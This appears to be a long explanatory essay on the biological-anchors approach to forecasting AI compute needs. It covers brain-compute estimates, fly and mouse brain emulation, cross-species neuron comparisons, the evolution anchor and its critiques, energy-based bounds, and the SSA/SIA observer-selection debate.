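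Carlsmith also used the visual cortex to estimate the whole brain's compute. An efficient image-recognition network can classify ten pictures a second, about the rate people manage, with 10^10 FLOP/s. His middle assumptions are that image classification takes up 1% of the visual cortex, that the visual cortex holds 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, and that fully matching people would take 100 times as much compute as the network uses. Together they imply 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls his assumptions about the share used for classification and the extra compute "very made-up".

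For the limit method, Carlsmith used Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts. At that power, a perfectly efficient computer could perform about 7×10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, and fewer if each erased more. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that running a brain takes more than this, partly because several of the experts he consulted were confident that it doesn't. The figure is not a strict upper limit, however, because a brain might compute without performing anything like a computer's operations.

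The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts estimated the rate at which spikes cross synapses, then used supercomputers' rate on a similar measure to convert this to between 10^16 and 3×10^17 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain with a single graphics chip instead, and his figure implies 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not check either estimate, and the gap between them, a factor of at least 100, is a reason not to rely on this method.

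Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and he gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. One reason he lists for a higher figure is a detailed neural-network model of a single neuron, which would imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. There are also reasons for a lower figure. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling every one may be wasteful. Evolution was also limited to cells that could grow, feed themselves and fit inside a skull, and it could never start again with a new design. Carlsmith finds these reasons more convincing. Eric Drexler, quoted in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, separately compares narrow AI tasks with the brain regions that do similar work, and concludes that computers running at about 10^15 FLOP/s already exceed the brain's basic capacity.

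A single Nvidia H100 chip could in theory supply Carlsmith's central figure. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s, can in theory perform more than 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 10^15 per chip. Memory is a bigger obstacle. The 2008 roadmap estimates that a spiking model of the human brain would take up 8,000 terabytes. That is about 28,000 times what Nvidia's later Blackwell Ultra chip can hold. Carlsmith assumed that enough memory would be available when he made his estimate.

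### Where brain emulation stands

To emulate a brain, researchers have to scan it to find how its neurons connect, then work out how those neurons behave. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats these as largely independent problems. Scanning is well ahead. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Maximilian Schons reports a common complaint from sceptics that scientists have had the wiring diagram of a worm since 1986, but there is still no convincing digital worm. The worm, *C. elegans*, has only about 300 neurons.

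Researchers have made more progress with fruit flies. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of a fly's central brain with about 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each neuron is modeled as leaky integrate-and-fire, one of the simplest kinds that spikes. It adds up incoming signals, gradually loses the total if nothing more arrives, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. All the neurons have the same electrical properties. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses in the wiring map multiplied by one constant, which the researchers adjusted.

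When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections, this happened in only one simulation out of 100. They then activated 106 types of neuron in the model, and used light to activate the same types in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did.

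Shiu and colleagues describe this as more than 90% accuracy. That slightly overstates the model's skill, since guessing "no" every time would have been right 87% of the time. But the model found 10 of the 14 types that work and raised only one false alarm, which is impressive for such crude neurons. It missed the role of a cell type called Usnea, probably because it leaves out neuropeptides, a class of signalling chemicals. When the researchers disabled a gene that Usnea cells need to make neuropeptides, the effect on the fly was the same as silencing the cells.

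Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a version of this model connected to a virtual body. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals to the brain model and commands back to the body. But only a few of the fly's more than 1,000 output neurons control the body, and the engineers set by hand how strongly each one affects it. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The brain model can't learn, and its visual activity has little effect on what the fly does.

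Two weeks after Eon announced the fly, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed why walking is poor evidence for a brain model. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, they connected the worm's wiring to a virtual fly body through a network trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. The worm's brain made the fly walk, even though worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, said that any random network might have done as well in Eon's fly. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and now works at Eon, accepted that the virtual fly was not a full copy.

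A more complete map covers a male fly's entire central nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues listed it in 2025, and Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented it to a wider public in September 2026 in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. It contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. The map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can now follow signals much further towards the muscles. Hobbyists soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that the wiring contributed little to the play in most of them. The Beat Saber fly had learned one piece of music and could not play another. Mineault also explains that a wiring map gives the number of synapses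 between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the neurons.

Mammal brains are much harder to map. The largest dense map of mouse brain tissue that Zanichelli and colleagues describe covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, and contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software traces the neurons, but people have to correct its mistakes, and by early 2025 they had fully corrected only about 2% of the neurons. Correcting a map of the whole mouse brain could cost $1 billion at current rates. But the cost of mapping is falling quickly. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. One new program also speeds up correction 84-fold.

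Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain already exist, but they don't copy the brain's wiring, because nobody has mapped it. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. They used brain scans to estimate which regions connect, and adjusted the model until its activity resembled scans of a person looking at pictures. This shows that computers can simulate that many neurons, but it isn't evidence that such a model could think.

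The fly model is therefore the best test so far of how much detail an emulation needs. It suggests that very simple neurons are enough to reproduce parts of some reflexes if the wiring is right. The model can't plan or learn, and those abilities might require more detail.

### From people to parrots, octopuses and bees

If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for 86 billion neurons, each neuron needs about 12,000 FLOP/s. Running one leaky integrate-and-fire neuron without its synapses takes about the same amount, according to the figures in Zanichelli and colleagues. The table applies this rate to other animals. The last column uses Carlsmith's full mechanistic range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for a person, so its values run from 1/100 to 100 times the central estimate.

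| Animal | Neurons | Central estimate (FLOP/s) | Range (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 257 billion | 3×10^15 | 3×10^13 to 3×10^17 |
| Human | 86 billion | 10^15 | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 billion | 4×10^13 | 4×10^11 to 4×10^15 |
| Raven | 2 billion | 2×10^13 | 2×10^11 to 2×10^15 |
| Common octopus | 500 million | 6×10^12 | 6×10^10 to 6×10^14 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 8×10^11 | 8×10^9 to 8×10^13 |
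| Honeybee | 1 million | 10^10 | 10^8 to 10^12 |

Even this range may be too narrow. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a mouse neuron and its synapses takes between 0.3 million and 4 million FLOP/s. The whole mouse brain would then take between 2×10^13 and 3×10^14 FLOP/s, or 25 to 350 times the central estimate in the table. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take up to 3×10^17 FLOP/s, about three times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

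Much of this error would shift the estimates for every animal in the same direction. If 10^4 FLOP/s is too low for a human neuron, it is probably too low for a macaw neuron as well, and a macaw brain would still need about 4% of the compute a human brain needs. The ranking depends instead on the assumption that a neuron takes the same amount of compute to run in every species.

That assumption is doubtful because some neurons have far more synapses than others. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the compute needed for an emulation to depend mostly on the number of synapses, since a brain has far more synapses than neurons. Neurons in the human cortex have about 7,000 synapses each. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, or only about 80 per neuron. Nearly all of an elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum. If elephant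 neurons have as many synapses as human neurons in the same regions, an elephant has about 60 trillion synapses and a person about 120 trillion. The elephant would then need half as much compute as a person, not three times as much as in the table.

Insect brains would also need less compute. The fly model has about 400 synapses per neuron, while the human brain as a whole has about 1,000 to 12,000. If the honeybee has as many synapses per neuron as the fly, its brain has about 400 million synapses. Carlsmith's central figure implies 1 to 10 FLOP/s per synapse, so the bee's brain would need between 4×10^8 and 4×10^9 FLOP/s, less than half the estimate in the table.

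Counting synapses could even reverse the order of the macaw and the octopus. The macaw has about six times as many neurons, so the octopus would need more compute if its neurons had more than six times as many synapses each. Differences nearly that large exist among mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a study that found two to five times as many synapses on neurons in the cortex of mice as on the corresponding neurons in macaques. How often neurons fire matters just as much in Carlsmith's method and could also differ between species.

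Leaving out the neurons in the octopus's arms lowers the estimate for the octopus to about 2×10^12 FLOP/s. This may understate its compute relative to the macaw's, because the arm neurons do some of the movement control that a macaw's brain does for its wings and feet.

### Enough compute and the least compute

Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain what a brain can show about compute. Suppose someone wants to build a brick bridge over a river and knows of only one bridge like it. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough. The builder still doesn't know whether 50,000 would be enough, because the count doesn't show how wasteful the old design was.

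A working brain shows that the amount of compute it uses is enough for what it does, but the minimum could be far lower. For example, a programmer could add two numbers by simulating a pocket calculator one transistor at a time. This would take a huge number of operations, although a computer can add the numbers directly in one.

Brains and computers are built differently, so Carlsmith has to estimate how much computation would match what the brain does. If his model leaves out something that thinking depends on, 10^15 FLOP/s might not be enough, even though the brain itself works. His figure is therefore an estimate of a sufficient amount, and it could be too high or too low.

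Actual simulations can also be a poor guide to the minimum compute needed. The cerebellum model ran 578 times slower than real time on a Japanese supercomputer with a top speed of 1.1×10^16 FLOP/s. In the time it took to simulate one second of activity, the machine could have performed about 6×10^18 operations. Much of that capacity probably went unused, because memory and the links between chips tend to limit large brain models more than processor speed does.

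Comparing intelligent animals can lower the estimate of how much compute an ability needs, because the animal that manages it with the least compute sets the upper bound. If a macaw solves the same problems as an animal with a much larger brain, those problems need no more than about 4×10^13 FLOP/s, assuming the conversion from neurons to compute is right. For the matching task that honeybees learned, the bound is about 10^10 FLOP/s. These bounds are generous, because the same brains also handle vision, flight and bodily functions. But they apply only to what the animals can do, so the human brain still sets the bound for human-level intelligence.

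Carlsmith also stresses that creating a system as capable as a brain could be extremely hard even with a computer able to run it.

### What separately evolved brains can test

The brain-emulation anchor starts from a finished brain, so unlike estimates based on repeated evolution, it would be the same whether evolution finds such brains easily or found one by a fluke. But it rests on a single design, and separately evolved brains might help show which details of that design are essential. Birds and mammals have similar circuits and some similar abilities, although many of their excitatory cell types differ. If an ability doesn't depend on mammalian cell types, a program might be able to leave out their peculiarities and use less compute.

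This inference is most convincing where two lineages do the same job with different chemistry. In the common octopus's vertical lobe, for example, connections between neurons grow stronger with use and stay stronger, as in the mammalian hippocampus, but without the receptor that mammals typically need. This lasting strengthening therefore doesn't require that receptor, and a program can probably represent it with a simple rule.

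Cell types are a weaker example. Comparing birds with mammals suggests that flexible cognition doesn't depend on either group's exact set of cell types. But a brain may still need some set of specialised cells, and modelling one set could take as much compute as modelling the other.

The inference also doesn't help anyone who wants to copy a brain. An emulation of a human brain would have to keep whatever its human cell types contribute, even if other kinds of brain can do without them, because the rest of the human brain depends on them. Comparing species can therefore reduce estimates of the compute needed to match what a brain does, but not of the compute needed to emulate one.

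Comparing animals is least useful for the details that take the most compute to simulate. In the roadmap's table, going from a spiking network to electrophysiology multiplies the compute by 10,000, and adding the concentrations of small molecules multiplies it by another 1,000. These details are largely ion channels and signalling chemicals, and birds, mammals, octopuses and insects all inherited versions of them from a common ancestor. Since no intelligent animal lacks them, comparing animals can't show whether intelligence needs them.

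Modellers can test this more directly by leaving out a detail and seeing what goes wrong, as happened with the neuropeptides in the fly model. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting detailed data on worms, young zebrafish and flies to find out which details matter before anyone tries to emulate a mammal. Such tests would be more persuasive if they covered several separately evolved brains, because a simplification that worked in a fly, a fish and an octopus would be less likely to depend on a quirk of one species. But the fly tests so far involve feeding and grooming, and a simplification that is harmless for those behaviours might still ruin an animal's ability to solve a new problem.

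## The compute evolution spent finding brains

Carlsmith's estimate covers only the compute needed to run a mind that already exists. Natural selection worked on nervous systems for about 600 million years, in an enormous number of animals, before it produced the human brain. The evolution anchor estimates the compute needed to search for general AI as the total neural computation those animals performed. People with that much compute could, at worst, repeat a process that has already worked once.

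### Cotra's estimate

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced the most influential version. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, wanted to predict when people could afford to train transformative AI, meaning software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The evolution anchor is one of six in the report, and it has three inputs:

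1. Animals with neurons have existed for about 600 million years, which Cotra rounds to 10^16 seconds.
2. About 10^21 animals are alive at any moment. This is a middling estimate for nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, whose population is probably between 10^20 and 10^22.
3. Each animal performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. The nematode *C. elegans* has some 7,500 synapses, so this is roughly one operation per synapse per second.

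Multiplying the last two figures gives 10^25 FLOP/s, Cotra's rough figure for all animals together. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

The search for human intelligence can be measured in worms because large brains are rare. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7×10^24 FLOP/s, a little less than the worms, and the human population was far smaller for nearly all of its history. Cotra describes the worm as a stand-in for our "average ancestor", which is misleading because hardly any of those 10^21 worms were our ancestors. She means the total to represent the whole animal kingdom, but she calculates it from worms alone.

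Cotra spent less time on this anchor than on any other and gave it only 10% weight. She thought engineers could improve on natural selection in fairly obvious ways, but she didn't lower the figure, partly because it might be too low for other reasons. The figure leaves out any computation cells did before true neurons evolved. For animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might also take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

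### Shulman and Bostrom's range

Shulman and Bostrom made a similar calculation in 2012. They asked what it would take to evolve intelligence with a genetic algorithm, where testing candidates usually uses more computation than generating them. Testing a candidate's intelligence probably requires running its brain, so they counted neurons. There are about 10^19 insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, insects would have 10^24 neurons in total. They multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals, to get 10^25. People before farming accounted for fewer than 10^18 of these neurons.

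They then calculated that a computer would need to run at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS to simulate 10^25 neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year. That is a speed, so it can't be compared directly with Cotra's total. A computer running at those speeds for a year, or about 3×10^7 seconds, would perform between 3×10^38 and 3×10^51 FLOP.

Only the top of the range follows from the paper's inputs. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year means running 10^9 times faster than real time. With 10^25 neurons to simulate, the computer must be 10^34 times as fast as one that simulates a single neuron in real time. The table applies this factor to the neuron models the paper lists.

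| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3×10^41 to 3×10^42 |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3×10^44 |
| Neurons with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4×10^47 |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | About 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4×10^50 to 4×10^51 |

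The lowest speed is therefore 10^34 FLOP/s, a thousand times the published 10^31. Shulman and Bostrom say that the coarsest models take two or three orders of magnitude less computation than simple neurons do. The published figure may come from subtracting three orders of magnitude twice.

The correction helps their argument. They wrote that even a century of hardware progress would not close the gap between the fastest computer of the time, at 10^16 FLOP/s, and the speed required. Ordinary computers were then becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century would add about fifteen orders of magnitude and bring the fastest computer to 10^31 FLOP/s. That would be just about enough for the least demanding version of the search under the published range, but a thousand times too slow under the corrected one.

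With very simple neurons, Shulman and Bostrom's inputs imply about 3,000 times as much computation as Cotra's. They assume a billion years of evolution, which accounts for a factor of three, and they count more neurons, which accounts for another factor of about 30. The remaining factor of 30 comes from the compute per neuron, since Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s for a worm with 300 neurons is only about 33 FLOP/s per neuron.

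Cotra's total leaves out insects, and Shulman and Bostrom's probably overcounts them. A fruit fly has about 50 million synapses. At Cotra's rate of one operation per synapse per second, 10^19 flies would perform 5×10^26 FLOP/s, or 50 times as much as the worms. But most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons, in which case insects would perform about as much as the worms. Including insects would therefore raise Cotra's total by a factor of 2 to 50, which is small compared with the ten orders of magnitude between the first and last rows of the table.

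### The cost of a world to evolve in

In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, Sempere objects that Cotra counted only the computation done by neurons. What a neuron does depends on what the animal senses, so a program that repeated evolution would also have to simulate the animal's surroundings, just as a Go program has to keep track of the board. Sempere did not know how detailed the simulated world would need to be. His examples range from the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5×10^11 FLOP/s, to a whole planet modelled as finely as weather forecasters model the atmosphere.

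In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt collect this and other criticisms. They calculate that running Minecraft's hardware for a billion years would add about 5×10^27 FLOP, and that a supercomputer used for atmospheric simulation would add about 4×10^29. Both amounts are negligible compared with 10^41.

However, those figures allow only one copy of Minecraft for all the animals on Earth. If every worm needed its own copy, the total would be about 5×10^48 FLOP, nearly all of it for the environment. The objection therefore matters only if the environment needs more than the 10^25 FLOP/s that Cotra already allows for neurons. Spread over the Earth's surface, that amount would provide 2×10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, enough to run a copy of Minecraft for every 25 square metres. This seems generous for creatures selected for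 solving problems, but it might not be if intelligence depends on fine details of bodies, food and materials.

Jennifer Lin's review of Cotra's report, as summarised by Ahuja and Schmidt, adds two more requirements. A program simulating evolution would need simulated bodies to connect brains to the environment, and a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one natural selection worked with. Lin gave no figure for either. Researchers might not know how to specify such a range, because brains can change their wiring as they grow and use more complicated feedback than the neural networks of 2020. The second requirement is more serious, because extra computation would not help if the program could never generate a good design.

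*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that neural computation is the wrong thing to count. When a person learns, brain activity directly improves the brain, but evolution improves DNA, and a neuron matters only through its effect on survival, as a heart or a gut does. The essay therefore counts atoms. It assumes one operation per atom per second for 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, then multiplies by a million to cover other life and the surroundings. Over 10^16 seconds, these inputs give 10^60 FLOP, although the essay's total is 10^70.

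Selection acts on whole organisms, as the essay says, but an engineer would have no reason to simulate digestion atom by atom to compare how well two animals solve puzzles. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. If so, 10^60 is the compute needed to copy natural history, and a search for intelligence could leave out almost all of that history.

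### Estimates from energy

Counting animals and neurons requires many guesses, so Ege Erdil, a researcher on AI forecasting, started from the energy that reaches the Earth. Ahuja and Schmidt describe the calculation. The Earth takes in about 4×10^24 joules of sunlight a year. By Landauer's principle, the law that Carlsmith used to limit the brain's computation, this energy could erase at most about 10^47 bits a year at a temperature of 3 kelvin, close to that of deep space. Erdil then made four reductions:

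- The Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer, which raises the minimum energy per bit by the same factor.
- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures.
- Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy.
- Only a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy does anything useful for evolution.

Together these reductions remove between ten and thirteen orders of magnitude. Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. The energy budget is well measured, but most of the reductions are guesses, so the total is less certain than its basis in physics suggests.

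Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the bound by replacing Landauer's principle with the efficiency of the human body or brain. A person surely turns energy into computation more efficiently than the average area of sunlit ground, so this gave upper bounds. They were about 2×10^40 FLOP using the whole body's energy and 6×10^40 using the brain's, slightly below Cotra's figure. Their best guesses were lower, about 2×10^37 and 9×10^37 FLOP.

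The brain's efficiency can't explain most of that reduction. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the energy in the system by the energy a brain uses per FLOP. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5×10^13 FLOP from each joule. At that rate, a billion years of sunlight would provide 2×10^47 FLOP, about three million times their upper bound. The rest of the reduction must come from other inputs, presumably the share of sunlight they count. That share is much less certain than a brain's energy use, so the new bounds are not clearly better than Erdil's.

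Photosynthesis gives a more natural limit, since animals live on energy that plants and algae have captured. Winfield's *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* uses an estimate of 3,000 exajoules (3×10^21 joules) a year, and half that before plants spread over the land some 390 million years ago. Over 600 million years this comes to about 1.5×10^30 joules. If all of it had powered brains as efficient as ours, they would have performed about 7×10^43 FLOP. Animals receive only a small part of this energy and use only some of that for neurons. Assuming, purely for illustration, that they receive 1% and use a tenth of that for neurons, the total is 7×10^40 FLOP, close to Cotra's estimate. The agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that 10^41 FLOP is a reasonable estimate of the neural computation itself.

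### What an engineer could leave out

All these totals include everything evolution did, much of which had nothing to do with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection works on other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and that the same lethal mutations keep recurring. Selection can even work against intelligence when the drawbacks of a better brain outweigh its benefits. A population can also get stuck with a design that no small change improves, whereas an engineer would notice the problem and change the selection criteria.

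Cotra adds that populations are far larger than an efficient search would need. The number of worms, for example, depends on how much food there is. Survival is also a noisy measure of ability, since luck affects which animals survive. An engineer could give every candidate the same series of problems, starting with easy ones. Such a test might take only minutes, whereas the totals above include every second of every animal's life.

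Nobody knows how much all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom write that it could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". These savings would reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16. The last figure is too low to be believable, because a human brain performs about 10^16 operations in ten seconds by Carlsmith's central estimate. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude makes sense only if the starting point is near the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, where most of the computation simulates the insides of neurons in great detail.

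The corrections for efficiency are therefore probably larger than those for the environment, and they change the estimate in the opposite direction. They are also less certain, because nobody has evolved anything close to an intelligent animal on a computer. Winfield writes that the most complex robot controllers evolved by 2014 had perhaps 100 artificial neurons, fewer than a worm has. Those experiments used only around 100 candidates and 1,000 generations, so they don't show that a larger search would fail. But engineers have no experience of making an evolutionary search efficient at the scale needed to evolve intelligence.

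### What several origins add

Cotra roughly estimates that all the animal brains in evolutionary history performed 10^41 FLOP of computation. If flexible cognition evolved separately in mammals, birds, cephalopods and insects, the average is 2.5×10^40 FLOP per origin. Dividing by four lowers the estimate by 0.6 orders of magnitude, or 0.5 if we leave out insects, the most doubtful case. These reductions are small compared with uncertainties of five or ten orders of magnitude, so it hardly matters whether there were one, three or four origins.

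Repeated origins are more useful as evidence about whether evolution was lucky. If intelligence had evolved only once, such a search might usually need far more than 10^41 FLOP. The table shows how likely the other lineages would have been to produce at least two or three origins, for different values of the compute usually needed, if successes occur independently and at a steady average rate. Like the earlier calculation with twenty lineages, it leaves out the human line.

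| Usual compute per origin (FLOP) | Expected origins from 10^41 FLOP | Chance of at least two | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^40 | 3 | 80% | 58% |
| 10^41 | 1 | 26% | 8% |
| 10^42 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 10^43 | 0.01 | 0.005% | 0.00002% |

If we count only birds and cephalopods, the evidence favours a typical compute requirement of 3×10^40 FLOP over one of 10^42 FLOP by a factor of about 170. Including insects raises that factor to more than 3,000. The extra origins barely change the average, but they make it much harder to believe that 10^41 FLOP was an unusually small amount for producing flexible cognition.

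The calculation has two limits. First, the lineages share an ancestor, and Shulman mentions in his slides that its nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend. The table doesn't include the compute needed to find such a nervous system. Second, only one lineage reached human level. For general AI, all that compute produced one success, so the average compute per success doesn't fall by even 0.6 orders of magnitude, and it would be higher if the same search had failed on many other planets.

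### An illustrative estimate for birds

Averages also don't show which lineages did the computation. By Shulman and Bostrom's count, insects had most of the neurons, and a crow's ancestors had very few. A rough estimate shows how small the bird lineage's share was. It covers birds and their ancestors since the split from mammals, but not side branches such as lizards, turtles and crocodiles. Its population figures are assumptions.

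| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the split (seconds) | 10^16 | 10^16 | 10^16 | About 320 million years |
| Animals alive at once | 10^10 | 10^11 | 10^12 | Assumed, and held constant |
| Neurons per animal | 10^7 | 10^8 | 10^9 | Assumed; a goldcrest has about 1.7×10^8, and early members of the lineage probably had far fewer |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 10^2 | 10^4 | 10^6 | Roughly Carlsmith's central figure and range |
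| Total (FLOP) | 10^35 | 10^39 | 10^43 | Product of the rows above |

The low and high totals require every input to be wrong in the same direction, so the truth is probably closer to the middle. The bird lineage's 10^39 FLOP isn't directly comparable with Cotra's 10^41, because Cotra assumes only about 33 FLOP/s per neuron for worms. At 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons would have performed about 3×10^45 FLOP in a billion years, roughly three million times the bird lineage's total. This ratio is more reliable than either total, since it doesn't depend on the compute per neuron as long as bird and insect neurons need similar amounts.

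Winfield made a comparable estimate for humans, using energy instead of computation. He divided our ancestry into seven stages, from single-celled organisms to hominids, and counted only the populations of direct ancestors, which he put at 1,000 to 10,000 for land animals. For each stage he multiplied the energy an individual uses before it reproduces by the number of generations and the population size. The published total is about 8,000 exajoules, but his inputs give about 800. The whole biosphere has captured about 5.7×10^12 exajoules since photosynthesis began. Applying his approach to birds, with 10,000 animals alive at once instead of 10^11, would reduce the central estimate from 10^39 to 10^32 FLOP.

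It is tempting to treat these smaller numbers as the true price of a clever animal, but there are three reasons not to.

The bird lineage began with an animal that already had a pallium and could learn. The estimate leaves out all the computation that came before that animal, so at most it measures how much evolution used to get from something like a lizard to a crow.

Birds also ate insects, fled from predators and competed with other animals, and those animals were part of what made intelligence useful. Winfield asks how much of life on Earth was necessary for people to evolve and concludes that untangling it is "almost certainly impossible", which is also true for crows.

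The most important reason is that we chose the bird lineage because it succeeded. Frogs, lizards and many groups of fish have also had hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and as far as anyone knows, none has produced an animal as intelligent as a raven. A fair estimate of the computation per success has to include the lineages that failed. The average for the whole animal kingdom is therefore a better guide to the computation we should expect a repeat of the search to need, even though most of evolution's computation took place in worms and insects that were never likely to become intelligent.

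### A bound on one method

Even a perfect measurement of the neural computation performed during evolution would describe only one way of finding a mind. If a blind search succeeded with 10^41 FLOP and was not unusually lucky, then about that much is enough for a blind search, but engineers with a better method could need far less.

Cotra's other anchors show how much the compute estimate depends on the method. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP in growing from an infant to a productive adult. If engineers could supply a good starting design and a learning method as efficient as a child's, training might need about that much. Cotra thought it would take more, and put the middle estimate for this anchor at around 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP. The evolution anchor, at 10^41 FLOP, is 17 orders of magnitude above the 10^24 FLOP a single brain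 performs while growing up. Cotra's anchors based on ordinary neural networks fall in between, at 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

She also gave direct evidence that evolution is an inefficient standard. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. By her figures, all the animals on Earth perform that many operations in about a hundredth of a second. If compute spent on evolution and on training were equally productive, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. The comparison shows that training can achieve far more than evolution with the same compute, but StarCraft is a narrow task, so it doesn't show that general AI would take little compute. Ahuja and Schmidt report that another critic, Marius Hobbhahn, would cut the anchor's weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient.

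Even with a large enough computer, engineers would still need a suitable environment, a test that rewards the right abilities, and a way of describing brains that includes some good ones. Natural selection had all three without anyone designing them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who rejects biological anchors altogether, argues that progress depends on new kinds of algorithm that nobody can foresee by adding up operations. In discussing his argument, the writer Scott Alexander compared such forecasts to a Victorian scientist's attempt to predict spaceships by extrapolating the size of ships, a comparison Ahuja and Schmidt repeat. Defenders of the anchors reply that researchers tend to find better algorithms soon after they get more computing power, which would make a compute estimate a fair guide to when general AI becomes possible. If Yudkowsky is right, engineers might succeed with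 a tiny fraction of 10^41 FLOP, or have that much and still not know how to build general AI.

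## Why observers cannot infer easiness from their own existence

The evolution anchor treats Earth's history as a typical search for intelligence. If Earth was extremely lucky, most searches of the same size would fail, and 10^41 FLOP would be far too low an estimate. We can't rule this out just because intelligence evolved on the one planet we have examined closely. Every civilisation that studies its own past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, however rarely that happens. This is an observer-selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because observers exist only where certain events happened.

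Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find prey. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, most civilisations would live on planets without it, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it isn't that hard. The same reasoning fails for human-level intelligence, because every civilisation will find it on its own planet, however hard it is to evolve. An engineer who surveyed what evolution had produced might conclude that sonar and intelligence were about equally difficult, but would have good evidence only about the difficulty of sonar.

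### God's Coin Toss

Philosophers disagree about what people can learn from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main views with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room and knows how the experiment works. Suppose you are one of them and discover that your room number is between 1 and 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

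Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among. Here, that is everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because either way everyone starts out without having seen theirs. Once you see that you are in one of the first ten rooms, the probability of heads rises to 100/101, or about 99%, because everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails.

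The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence that many observers exist. In practice, people combine it with SSA, and "SIA" here means the combination. You multiply the ordinary probability of each possibility by the number of observers it contains whose situation looks exactly like yours, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. Before you see your number, a thousand people would be in your situation after tails and ten after heads, so tails is 100 times as likely. Once you have seen it, ten people would be in your situation either way, so the probability of heads is 50%.

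| Probability of heads | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before you see your room number | 50% | About 1% |
| After you learn it is between 1 and 10 | About 99% | 50% |

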